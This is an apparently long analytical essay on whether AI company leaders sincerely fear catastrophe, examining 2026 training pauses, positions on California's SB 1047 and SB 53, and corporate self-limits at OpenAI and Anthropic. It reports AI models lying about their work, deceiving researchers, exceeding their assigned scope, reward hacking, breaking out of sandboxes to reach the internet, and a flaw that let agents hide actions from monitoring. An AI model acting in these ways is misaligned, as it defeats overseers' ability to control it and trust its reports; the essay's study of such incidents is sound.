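In late September OpenAI also cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to a Wall Street Journal report described in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), the model had ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests. OpenAI described the problem more mildly, saying the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, days before Anthropic's shares began trading. Customers waited between 17 and 47 days longer than planned for an improved Astra, and could use GPT-6 Astra in the meantime. Few businesses would pay for an assistant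 that lies about its work, so OpenAI had a good commercial reason to wait.

| Decision in 2026 | Trigger | Length | Reported cost | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic discards part of a training run | reward hacking | one-off | three days of training | none reported |
| Anthropic freezes its RL environments | faults outpacing reviewers | about a month | no figure | none reported |
| Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview | hacking ability | no end date announced | no figure | public could see it was not on general sale |
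| OpenAI pauses RL on models for release | Hugging Face break-in; Astra's hacking ability | two weeks | no total | two outside groups analysed the break-in |
| OpenAI holds its largest RL run | the same | until 28 August | no figure | none reported |
| Anthropic closes riskier RL environments | break-ins during tests | several weeks, longer for some | no figure | METR review planned |
| Meta delays Muse | safety and security | several months | no figure | none reported |
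| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | research model reached the internet | 11 days | no figure | none reported before training resumed |
| OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra | deception and overstepping in tests | 17 to 47 days until GPT-6.2 | no figure | none reported |

### Fear of extinction or of the next incident

After the break-ins, executives had many reasons to pause that had nothing to do with extinction. Members of Congress introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act" in July that would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their models, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office. OpenAI had filed confidentially in June to go public and was defending lawsuits over harm to users. Several of its senior safety staff had recently left. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort but that more researchers would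 have quit if it hadn't paused.

Altman denied that he was reacting to a single incident. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* reports that he told TIME that OpenAI's most capable models had shown "various degrees of misalignment" while improving faster than the company expected. His account is plausible, because a leader who already feared losing control of AI would take the break-in as evidence that containment works worse than he had thought. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) cites a source who said that the Hugging Face incident had begun a wider change in how the AI companies thought about scaling safely. We therefore can't tell from the timing of a pause whether a leader fears extinction or a lawsuit.

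Refusing to pause would have been stronger evidence of a leader's beliefs than pausing was. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after such a break-in 90% of leaders who see at least a 10% chance of catastrophe would pause, as would 70% of those who think the risk negligible. If we initially put the probability that a leader is in the first group at 50%, the pause raises it only to 56%, whereas carrying on would have lowered it to 25%.

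The hold on OpenAI's largest run is better evidence than the two-week pause. OpenAI said it wanted to see how models behaved in smaller runs, and to gather more evidence of alignment, before training at full scale. A company worried only about lawsuits could have sealed its sandboxes and carried on, since the larger run had not yet harmed anyone. If half of the believers and a quarter of the sceptics would have held the run back, the hold raises the probability of belief from 50% to 67%. But a sceptic might also hold back a run that he expected to produce a model customers couldn't trust, as happened with GPT-6.1 Astra.

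The pauses were short, but competition could explain why even a leader who feared a superhuman model didn't pause for longer. Such a leader would have known that alignment was still unsolved after August. The companies mainly repaired their sandboxes and monitoring, then went back to building more capable models. Anthropic itself says that reliably finding a model's most worrying behaviour before release remains difficult, and that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance.

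Competition is a weaker excuse for keeping outsiders out of the decision to restart training. OpenAI had promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", which left it to judge its own work. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another group that evaluates AI safety, reported several vulnerabilities that they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. By then, OpenAI had been training its most capable models again for three weeks.

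## Positions on liability, shutdown and pause laws

OpenAI judged for itself whether its repairs were good enough to resume training. A law could give that decision to a regulator or a court, for OpenAI and every rival at once. An executive who opposes such a law can't easily argue that it would put his company at a disadvantage to rivals, so he must have some other objection, and outsiders can check whether it is sound.

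The clearest test was California's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047). State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, and the state Senate approved it 32 to 1 in May, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). Both houses passed the final version at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. By then several companies had given the state their views on the bill in writing, which makes those views easier to examine than a general call for regulation.

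### What the bill required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a new AI model only if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million in computing power. The bill required developers to take reasonable care to keep such models from causing or enabling "critical harm". This meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also meant harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human supervision and did what would be a crime if a person did it. This last category comes closest to the loss of control that AI leaders warn about.

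The bill required a developer, before training began, to be able to promptly shut down the training, the model itself, and every copy or modified version under its control. The developer also had to write down the conditions under which it would do so. The state didn't set those conditions, so a company could have complied for years without stopping anything. Another clause came closer to mandating delay by forbidding developers to release a model that carried an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

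Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, objected to the shutdown clause in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024). She wrote that no entrepreneur would want to build a product around an AI system if its developer could "pull the plug at any time". But a company such as OpenAI, which serves its models from data centres, can already withdraw them. The bill didn't require developers to shut down copies that other people had downloaded and were running on their own machines, which developers couldn't control. The clause would have placed little burden on most frontier companies, so supporting it would have been weak evidence of fear.

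The bill based liability on fault. The Attorney General could sue a developer for breaking the law. In deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care, a court could consider the quality of its safety plan, whether it had followed the plan, and how the plan compared with those of rivals. If a violation led to death, injury, theft or property damage, the court could impose a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computation used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations, on top of damages. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024), urging Newsom to veto the bill, complained of "untenable liability risks regardless of culpability", which is hard to reconcile with a duty to take reasonable care.

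The bill would also have let the state act before anyone was hurt. The same fines would have applied if a violation posed an imminent risk to public safety, and a court could have ordered a developer to stop any violation. For example, if a company released a model without checking whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, the Attorney General could have acted before an attack happened. From 2026, developers would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year. These measures were not drastic by the standards of people who feared a catastrophe. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called the bill "the bare minimum" and pointed out that no company would need a government agency's permission to train a model.

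### Anthropic's amendments

In July 2024 Anthropic (2024) told the legislature that it didn't support the bill as written, but would if lawmakers made all the changes the company wanted. It agreed that private firms have too little incentive to manage catastrophic risks. It mainly objected to enforcement before harm occurred, because nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its own leaders, including Amodei, had spent months drafting the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the first launch under it still exposed many ambiguities. Regulators who had never built a frontier model might therefore enforce the wrong precautions.

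Anthropic wanted each company to write its own safety plan. Before any harm occurred, the state would punish companies only for failing to publish or follow a plan, lying about it, or creating an imminent catastrophic risk. If a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share liability, even if somebody else had misused the model. Anthropic argued that developers can train AI to refuse harmful requests, which makes them different from a laptop maker, whom nobody would hold responsible for a terrorist's use of a laptop.

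| What Anthropic asked for in July 2024 | What the legislature passed in August 2024 |
|---|---|
| Much narrower enforcement before harm | Fines for safety violations only after harm or at imminent risk, but court orders against any violation |
| Safety plan's quality to count in judging reasonable care | Adopted, as one of several factors |
| No new Frontier Model Division | Division dropped, but an existing agency got some of its powers and a new board had to approve that agency's rules |
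| No rules on uniform pricing of computing and models | Dropped |
| No identity checks on customers renting huge amounts of computing | Kept |
| 15 days to report a safety incident | 72 hours |
| No whistleblower rules for contractors | Kept |

The Nation (2024) reported that Wiener liked most of these proposals but was reluctant to give up enforcement before harm occurred. A researcher at a leading company told the magazine that colleagues who worked on safety were "annoyed with the Anthropic letter". On 21 August Amodei wrote to Newsom that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and the version Anthropic had asked for. He added that the company thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but wasn't certain (Anthropic, 2024).

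Amodei's drafting objections were probably genuine, because he warmed to the bill after getting half of what he wanted. If he had invented them to hide his hostility, he would have had little reason to do that. Still, his support was lukewarm for someone who had guessed a year earlier that there was a 10% or 20% chance of AI going wrong. He told Newsom that serious misuse might be only one to three years away, that companies like his could manage the burden of complying, and that Congress probably wouldn't act in time. All three are reasons to support the bill strongly. He explained that he held back because "burdensome or illogical rules" could discredit the whole effort to regulate catastrophic risk. That worry is sensible, but it could also justify waiting indefinitely for a better bill.

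Anthropic's preference for liability is some evidence of which catastrophes it had in mind. Liability deters a company only if someone survives to sue and the company can pay. American agencies value a life at $10 million. At that rate, damages for 150,000 deaths would equal the $1.5 trillion at which investors valued Anthropic when it went public in 2026. Further deaths would cost its shareholders nothing more, and human extinction would leave nobody to bring a suit. An executive who worried mainly about extinction should therefore care most about the power to stop a company before it causes harm, which Anthropic wanted to narrow.

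Anthropic would have kept that power for imminent catastrophic risks, but somebody has to recognise such a risk in time. Liability for smaller accidents might encourage precautions that also prevent bigger ones. Still, Amodei's letter to Newsom mostly concerned people misusing AI for cyberattacks and biological weapons, and liability suits those dangers much better than it suits extinction. His position is good evidence that he took survivable disasters seriously, but weaker evidence of what he believed about extinction.

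He also wrote that detailed rules could make more sense once the industry had established best practices, perhaps in as little as two or three years. Two years later was August 2026. By then Anthropic had already restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, so one of the capabilities he had warned about had arrived when he had expected. If he still opposes detailed rules in late 2027, he will need a better reason than that the field is new.

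### The argument for waiting for Congress

OpenAI publicly opposed the bill on the same day Amodei wrote to Newsom. In the letter from OpenAI (2024), Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, argued that the federal government should regulate frontier AI because the technology affects national security and competition with China. He wrote that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and that states would compete with federal agencies for the few people who understand the risks. He also warned that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California.

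Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That is slightly unfair, since Kwon objected to state agencies enforcing safety plans against weapons of mass destruction. But he did not argue against the shutdown clause or the liability rules, or propose wording that would have satisfied OpenAI.

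A person who fears a catastrophe may well prefer federal law, but opposing California's SB 1047 makes sense for them only if Congress is likely to act and the state law would hinder it. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a federal law would cut the risk of catastrophe by two percentage points and SB 1047 would cut it by one. Even if passing SB 1047 ruled out any federal law, someone who cared only about that risk should prefer SB 1047 unless they thought Congress had a more than 50% chance of acting. At a 20% chance, waiting for Congress would cut the risk by an expected 0.4 points, compared with 1 point for SB 1047.

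SB 1047 wouldn't have ruled out a federal law. Under one of its clauses, the bill didn't apply where federal law preempted it, so Congress could have replaced it at any time. Kwon could still have argued that the bill would do harm in the meantime, as he did when he warned about scarce experts.

Kwon's letter also listed federal bills that OpenAI supported. One backed the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that studied AI risks. Another widened access to research computing, and a third aimed to strengthen the AI workforce through education. As he described them, none would have limited what a frontier company could train or sell. Executives who believed in the risks would therefore be expected to support these bills, but so would sceptics who wanted to look cooperative.

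Newsom vetoed the bill without adopting OpenAI's main argument. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing, and that the state should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill selected models by their size and cost, so it could burden harmless uses of large models, miss dangerous small ones, and give the public a false sense of security. An AI executive who sincerely feared AI could have made the same criticism, but we would then expect that executive to ask for a wider law.

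The prediction that companies would leave was also doubtful. Newsom had reason to take it seriously, since he counted 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies in California. Wiener answered that people in the tech industry had made the same prediction about the state's 2018 privacy law, and that it hadn't come true. The bill also defined a developer by the models it trained, not by where its offices were, so a company that moved its headquarters might still have been covered.

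The cost of compliance doesn't explain much either. As Amodei pointed out to Newsom, OpenAI and Google had already adopted frameworks similar to the safety plans the bill required. The bill mainly added outside audits, a duty to be honest with the public, and the state's power to take companies to court. Executives who meant to keep their promises had the least to lose from these additions, though they might still have feared an overzealous prosecutor. They also had something to gain if they worried about their successors, whom they couldn't choose and had much less reason to trust than themselves. Wiener told legislators that "we don't know who will run these companies in a year or five years", or what profit pressures they would face.

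OpenAI's opposition therefore counts against a strong belief in catastrophe. If 40% of believers and 80% of sceptics in that position would have opposed the bill (again, invented figures), the opposition lowers the probability of belief from 50% to 33%. It is less clear how far this applies to Altman, because Kwon signed the letter and Altman's public statements had changed. Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, a newsletter article from December 2024, quotes his 2015 description of superhuman machine intelligence as probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. It also quotes him saying "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct" in late 2023, months after he signed the extinction statement. If he sincerely held that view by 2024, opposing SB 1047 was consistent with it.

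### Google, Meta and Musk

Google told lawmakers that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for developing and deploying AI, The Markup reported. That is poor evidence of what Hassabis believes about AI risk, because he runs Google's AI laboratory, not the whole company.

Meta had a more specific interest because it published its Llama models for anyone to download. It argued that developers would stop doing this if they feared being held responsible for what strangers did with their code. Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer, accused the bill's sponsors of "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Anthropic had made much the same point about missing standards and concluded that companies should write their own,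 whereas Meta fought the bill. Meta's opposition doesn't show that Zuckerberg was insincere, because he had said in April 2024 that nothing the industry would work on in the next year came close to posing an existential risk, as Obsolete reports.

Musk was the only one of these leaders to back the bill without asking for changes. On 26 August he posted that it was "a tough call" but that California should probably pass it, and cited the "risk to the public", according to Fortune (2024). SB 1047 would have applied to his company once it trained a model above the threshold. But he was a late entrant trying to catch OpenAI and Google, so he might have welcomed anything that slowed them, and he risked little by posting on his own social network.

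Of the five companies' leaders, Amodei and Musk came closest to endorsing SB 1047, and they are also the two who have given double-digit odds of catastrophe. If two of the five had leaned towards the bill at random, the chance of it being this pair would have been one in ten. This is modest evidence that the stated odds reflect real beliefs.

Critics of AI safety laws often suspect that large companies want rules that smaller competitors can't afford. Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) warned that the bill would concentrate AI further in the hands of a few large companies and harm open-source developers. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) said the bill would create "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles" for a competitive industry. They may have been right about the bill's effect. Its $100 million threshold exempted almost every start-up, but many start-ups build on free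 models that companies such as Meta might have stopped releasing.

As an account of the companies' motives, though, the suspicion doesn't fit what they did. Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed the bill, even though they had a great deal to gain from keeping newcomers out. Anthropic asked to change the rules on adapting existing models so that the rules would burden only larger, richer companies. Obsolete adds that if talk of extinction served the interests of big technology companies, more of their leaders would be expected to engage in it, but the heads of Microsoft and Nvidia had dismissed the danger.

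### After the veto

In 2025 Wiener tried again with a milder bill, SB 53, which the state Senate passed 37–0 and Newsom signed that September. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) explained in July that SB 53 would require developers to disclose whether they could shut a model down, whereas SB 1047 would have required them to keep that ability. According to a later analysis by the same committee, the bill had also become less demanding about models that a company uses only internally. Developers would send a state office confidential summaries of their risk assessments for those models, and would not have to publish them. The public would therefore learn less about systems such as the research model that gained limited internet access at OpenAI in September 2026.

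Anthropic clearly supported SB 53, which it had not done for SB 1047. SB 53's weaker demands may explain the change, but the bill was also the kind Anthropic had asked for in July 2024, when it called for published safety plans and honesty about them. A company that already published such a plan would gain from making its rivals do the same, whatever its leaders thought about extinction. Two industry bodies, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed even this weaker bill. Three other business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it unless the legislature amended it. Because such groups speak for many members, their opposition can't be attributed to any one executive.

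In 2026 Anthropic made a conditional offer to slow down, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk supported Amodei's September appeal. These statements went further than either bill, but they weren't binding, and a company can withdraw one without paying a fine. The industry had already made voluntary commitments on testing and safety to the White House and at international meetings before SB 1047 reached Newsom, and OpenAI still cut its testing times afterwards.

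A court could have enforced SB 1047, but nothing in it required companies to slow down together. A leader's position on it therefore can't show how he would respond to an enforceable law requiring a joint slowdown. An executive who sincerely wanted a joint slowdown would have reason to ask for such a law, because President Trump's rejection of Amodei's proposal left the companies with only their promises to each other.

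The September endorsements were a bigger change for Altman and Hassabis than for Amodei and Musk, because OpenAI and Google had opposed a much weaker measure two years earlier. Their leaders may have grown more worried as the models improved, or may find it easier to endorse an essay than a statute. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act could help distinguish these explanations. Its shutdown requirement resembles SB 1047's, but it is a federal bill, so OpenAI couldn't oppose it for the reason Kwon gave in 2024. Supporting it would show little about a leader's beliefs, because a company that runs its own models can comply cheaply. For the same reason, a leader who said he wanted to slow the whole industry would struggle to justify opposing it.

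## Limits the companies placed on themselves

Executives who want limits on AI can write them into their own company's charter, contracts and policies without waiting for a legislature. OpenAI and Anthropic both did so years before any law required it, and both have since loosened some of those limits as they became more expensive to keep.

### Why a founder would give up control

Self-binding means limiting one's own later choices in a way that is hard to undo. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew block their ears with wax, tie him to the mast and ignore him if he begs them to untie him. The plan works because the crew can't hear the song and so aren't tempted by it.

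An AI founder could have a similar reason to give up some control. When he starts, he has little to lose by being cautious. Ten years later he may own shares worth billions and have a rival about to overtake him, and he may talk himself into a launch he would once have thought reckless. He may also distrust whoever runs the company after him. Giving someone else the power to stop him makes sense if he thinks AI could kill everyone, but it gains him only other people's approval if he thinks the danger is imaginary.

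The limit will restrain him later only if

q × C > G

where q is the chance that somebody enforces it, C is what he loses if they do, and G is what he gains by breaking it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that q is 50% and C is $4 billion, so breaking the limit has an expected cost of $2 billion. That will deter him from a forbidden launch worth $1 billion but not from one worth $10 billion. A limit can therefore hold for years while a company is small and fail once it is large, even if nobody has changed their mind about the danger.

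Who can amend the limit also matters. A founder who can lawfully repeal it never has to break it, so he risks only some embarrassment.

A founder who fears AI may still refuse to accept limits on his power, because he trusts his own judgement more than any board's and thinks the world is safer if nobody can overrule him. Keeping control is therefore only weak evidence that he doesn't believe in the danger, while giving it up is stronger evidence that he does.

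### OpenAI's nonprofit and profit cap

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a for-profit company to raise money for its research, kept it under the nonprofit's control and limited what investors could earn. Microsoft initially invested $1 billion and agreed to cap its returns at 100 times that amount, according to Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*. Microsoft got no seat on the nonprofit's board.

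OpenAI's cap on profits cost investors almost nothing in 2019, since a $1 billion investment would have to return $100 billion before the cap took any of their gains. By late 2024, investors took the cap seriously enough to want it removed, and they provided $6.6 billion that year on condition that the money would become debt unless OpenAI converted to a conventional company with no cap.

In a statement quoted in TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*, OpenAI said the profit cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". This explanation is only partly convincing. If competition keeps profits down, investors will never reach the cap, so keeping it would cost them nothing. They presumably wanted it removed because they thought they might reach it. But OpenAI was also competing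 for investment, and investors who can buy uncapped shares in a rival need a good reason to accept capped ones.

The profit cap mostly affects who gets rich if AI goes well, so dropping it shows little about whether Altman expects AI to go badly.

### The board's attempt to remove Altman

The nonprofit's power over the company was a more serious limit, because its directors could dismiss the chief executive. They dismissed Altman in November 2023. Nolan (2025), in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*, reports that early accounts attributed the dismissal to concerns about his leadership and his communication with the board, particularly about AI safety. Over the following week, employees revolted en masse and Altman briefly went to Microsoft before returning to his old job.

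OpenAI's board had the formal power to dismiss the chief executive, but it couldn't make employees work for someone else. If the staff left, the nonprofit would control very little. Unlike Ulysses' crew, many of OpenAI's employees were tempted themselves, because they stood to gain from the company's growth. Later directors could also see from the episode that dismissing a popular chief executive might fail.

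Altman's return to OpenAI suggests that he wasn't much afraid of his own incentives, because a person who sets up overseers out of distrust for his future self should expect to disagree with them when they act. His return doesn't show that he dismissed the danger of AI, since he may have thought that the board had made a mistake and that OpenAI would be safer with him in charge.

### The promise to help a rival

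In its 2018 charter, OpenAI warned that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for safety precautions. It promised to stop competing with another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project", and start helping it, if that project came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. Keeping that promise would be very strong evidence that OpenAI's leaders feared a race. But OpenAI gave up little by making it, because few people in 2018 thought anyone was within two years of AGI. OpenAI also left itself to judge whether a rival was safe enough and close enough to qualify.

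By 2026 the trigger no longer looked remote. *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) cites OpenAI's prediction that AI might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. If Anthropic is at a similar stage, it may already have an even chance of automating AI research within two years. OpenAI could reply that it is ahead of Anthropic, or that automating research doesn't meet its charter's definition of AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

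Euronews (2026) reports that the new principles OpenAI published in April 2026 leave out the promise. Altman wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" to it and that the only solution is to share the technology broadly so that no one has the ring. If he means this, he has an honest reason to abandon the promise, since merging two leading projects would concentrate power. But the promise was supposed to prevent a race, and spreading AGI among many companies doesn't do that.

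OpenAI and Microsoft removed another limit that month. For years, Microsoft could have lost some of its rights to OpenAI's models if OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI, according to Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026). Microsoft's licence now lasts until 2032 whether or not OpenAI reaches AGI, and OpenAI no longer has to announce it if it does. The old clause could have kept a very powerful system out of an investor's hands, but it also gave OpenAI a commercial reason to declare AGI early, so its removal is poor evidence about anyone's fear of catastrophe.

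### Control after the 2025 recapitalisation

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation in which the nonprofit would merely hold shares. Musk was among those who challenged the plan in court. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. The company said it made this decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

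The recapitalisation went ahead that October. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company's shares, worth about $130 billion, while Microsoft held roughly 27% and employees and other investors held 47%. The foundation also holds a special class of stock that lets it appoint every director of the company and replace them at any time. Gioino (2026) therefore confuses ownership with control in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, which describes the nonprofit as ceding 74% of its control.

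The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the other terms:

- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only its mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair can't be a director of the company, though he may attend its board meetings.
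- The company can't change its mission without the foundation's written approval.

On paper, OpenAI's memorandum with California's attorney general is stronger than anything the company had promised in its charter. The attorney general can take OpenAI to a San Francisco court, and neither party can end the agreement alone. However, the memorandum specifies no penalty for a breach. The foundation's board can also give up its special stock. It must notify the attorney general at least 21 days before agreeing to a change of control or mission, but it doesn't need permission. The attorney general would have to find other legal grounds to stop the change.

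The largest weakness is that the overseers and the people they oversee are mostly the same. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* described the foundation's and company's boards as virtually identical in 2025 and said the foundation's directors largely defer to Altman, who is one of them. In July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. By October, nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sat on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a website critical of OpenAI. According to the same site, Altman and fellow director Adam D'Angelo personally held shares in Cerebras, a chip company that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the memorandum.

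OpenAI says the overlap is meant to "avoid fragmented governance", which is sensible for most companies. But someone who wanted protection from his own incentives would want separate overseers, so that they could disagree with him.

OpenAI kept nonprofit control in its recapitalisation after discussions with two attorneys general who could have opposed the whole deal, so an executive with no fear of AI might have accepted the same terms. The recapitalisation is therefore little evidence of Altman's beliefs in either direction. The original decision to create a controlling nonprofit is better evidence, because no regulator had asked for it. But several founders made that decision, and OpenAI had no product to sell at the time.

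### The missing word "safely"

OpenAI's tax filings for 2022 and 2023 gave its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The filing for 2024, released in November 2025, changed this to ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofits at Tufts University and first noticed the change, sees it as a sign that OpenAI puts profit ahead of safety. He also argues that it will be hard to hold the boards of OpenAI's foundation and its for-profit company accountable for safety if neither organisation's mission mentions it.

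Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, traced the same filings and joked that OpenAI could now start focusing on financial returns. But the new wording is nearly the same as the mission in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which also contains long passages about safety and which OpenAI has agreed with California to keep publishing. The word "safely" appears only in the filings for 2022 and 2023, though earlier ones mention "safe AI technology".

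Ebrahim's point about accountability is stronger than the inference about motives. Directors who must consider only the mission when they decide about safety would have clearer instructions if the mission mentioned safety. A company could hardly claim that extinction benefits all of humanity, but it could easily claim that a launch with a 2% risk of extinction does. The deletion is almost worthless as evidence of what Altman believes, because neither removing a word from a tax form nor leaving it in requires any sacrifice.

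### Christiano on the safety committee

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and safety committee. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center and later advised the US government on AI. He attends meetings of the company's board as a non-voting observer.

On the day of his appointment, Christiano estimated a 4% chance of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control within a year, and 15% within three. Those figures imply a risk of about 6% a year in the second and third years. He warned that most people could die if humanity permanently lost control of a superintelligent AI. He also wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, wasn't on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He said the world should judge developers by behaviour that outsiders can verify.

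A leader who thought the danger was a myth would be taking a risk by giving Christiano a say over launches, because the committee can block a release and his resignation in protest would do OpenAI far more damage than an unknown director's. But OpenAI needed credibility after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and the memorandum gave it a year to have a second director who served only on the foundation's board. *OpenAI Report Card* points out that the appointment came about six weeks before that deadline.

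OpenAI may not have met the deadline in the way California expected. The memorandum refers to a "current" foundation director, and OpenAI had said that a second director would "transition" to serving only the foundation, which suggests that someone would leave the company's board. OpenAI instead appointed a newcomer, so nobody had to leave. Its critics still accept that it met the minimum requirement.

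Some safety researchers feared that the appointment would weaken Christiano more than it restrained OpenAI. One commented on the LessWrong copy of his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* that being affiliated with OpenAI had led researchers, including Christiano and the commenter, to behave in "low-integrity ways". Christiano's blunt criticism of the industry on his first day is weak evidence against this fear. His votes on particular launches would be much better evidence if they became public.

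### Anthropic's trust and its founders

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance profit against its public purpose, but its board decides how to weigh them. Companies whose leaders do not fear human extinction use the same legal form. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is more unusual. It is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company.

The trust can elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors. It can't dismiss Amodei directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, though directors it had chosen presumably could. It has no claim on the profits and generally can't vote on other matters.

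The founders have also kept much of the power. Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that only one of Anthropic's five classes of stock is for sale. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, a single special share gives the seven founders 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and each founder who remains has one vote on how to use it. Public shareholders have the other 49.9%. Zuckerberg has long had similar control of Meta, and he has not claimed to need it for humanity's survival.

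Anthropic's structure limits its investors much more than its founders. Shareholders can't force Amodei to launch something he thinks is dangerous, but they also can't remove him if he becomes reckless. Only the trust could remove him, and Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them.

That exception matters because OpenAI's employees overturned their board's decision without a formal vote. At Anthropic, a similar alliance of leaders and staff would have a lawful way to win, and everyone in it would have money at stake. Each founder held more than 240 million shares or options in September 2026. At $74 a share, a decision by the trust's directors that cut the price by 10% would cost each founder about $1.8 billion on paper.

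But Anthropic's staff might not side with the founders. Jacob Coxon left the company because he thought the risk was intolerable, and Evan Hubinger, who stayed, publicly agrees that AI could kill everyone. Employees who share their concerns might support the trust against a founder who wanted to take chances. The arrangement would then work better than a trust that nobody could overrule but that no employees supported.

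Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic only after enough founders have left, and thinks it looks more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety. If he is right, the trust restricts the founders' successors more than the founders themselves. That would fit people who sincerely fear AI and trust their own judgement, but also people who enjoy being in charge. The founders could have distinguished these explanations by giving the trust a veto over dangerous launches and giving up any power to override it.

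### Promises to pause

A company's governance determines who decides whether to take a risk, and its frontier safety framework is supposed to limit what those people can decide. Anthropic's framework, for example, originally included a pledge to pause even if its rivals carried on.

Anthropic's promise to pause already had an exception in May 2025. A footnote in that month's version of its Responsible Scaling Policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections and thereby posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the risk. It promised that in that case it would acknowledge the overall danger and make a significant effort to persuade the US government to act. In February 2026, it dropped the commitment to pause regardless of what competitors did.

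The footnote relies on the argument from counterfactual risk, which someone who puts the total risk at 25% can accept as readily as someone who puts it at 1%. But every company can make the same argument, so if one loosens its safeguards, the others may follow, each thinking it is only responding to someone else's recklessness. By 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind had added similar exceptions to their own frameworks, though OpenAI promised to announce it publicly if it relaxed its safeguards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three companies each have a 10% chance a year of loosening their safeguards for reasons of their own. If they act independently, the chance that all three do so in the same year is 0.1%. If each loosens its safeguards whenever another does, the chance is 27%.

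In the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI also promised to halt development of any model with "critical" capabilities. The promise may have caused some of Astra's delay in August 2026, but OpenAI itself decided when the safeguards were good enough. Google DeepMind had written only that it "might" put development on hold.

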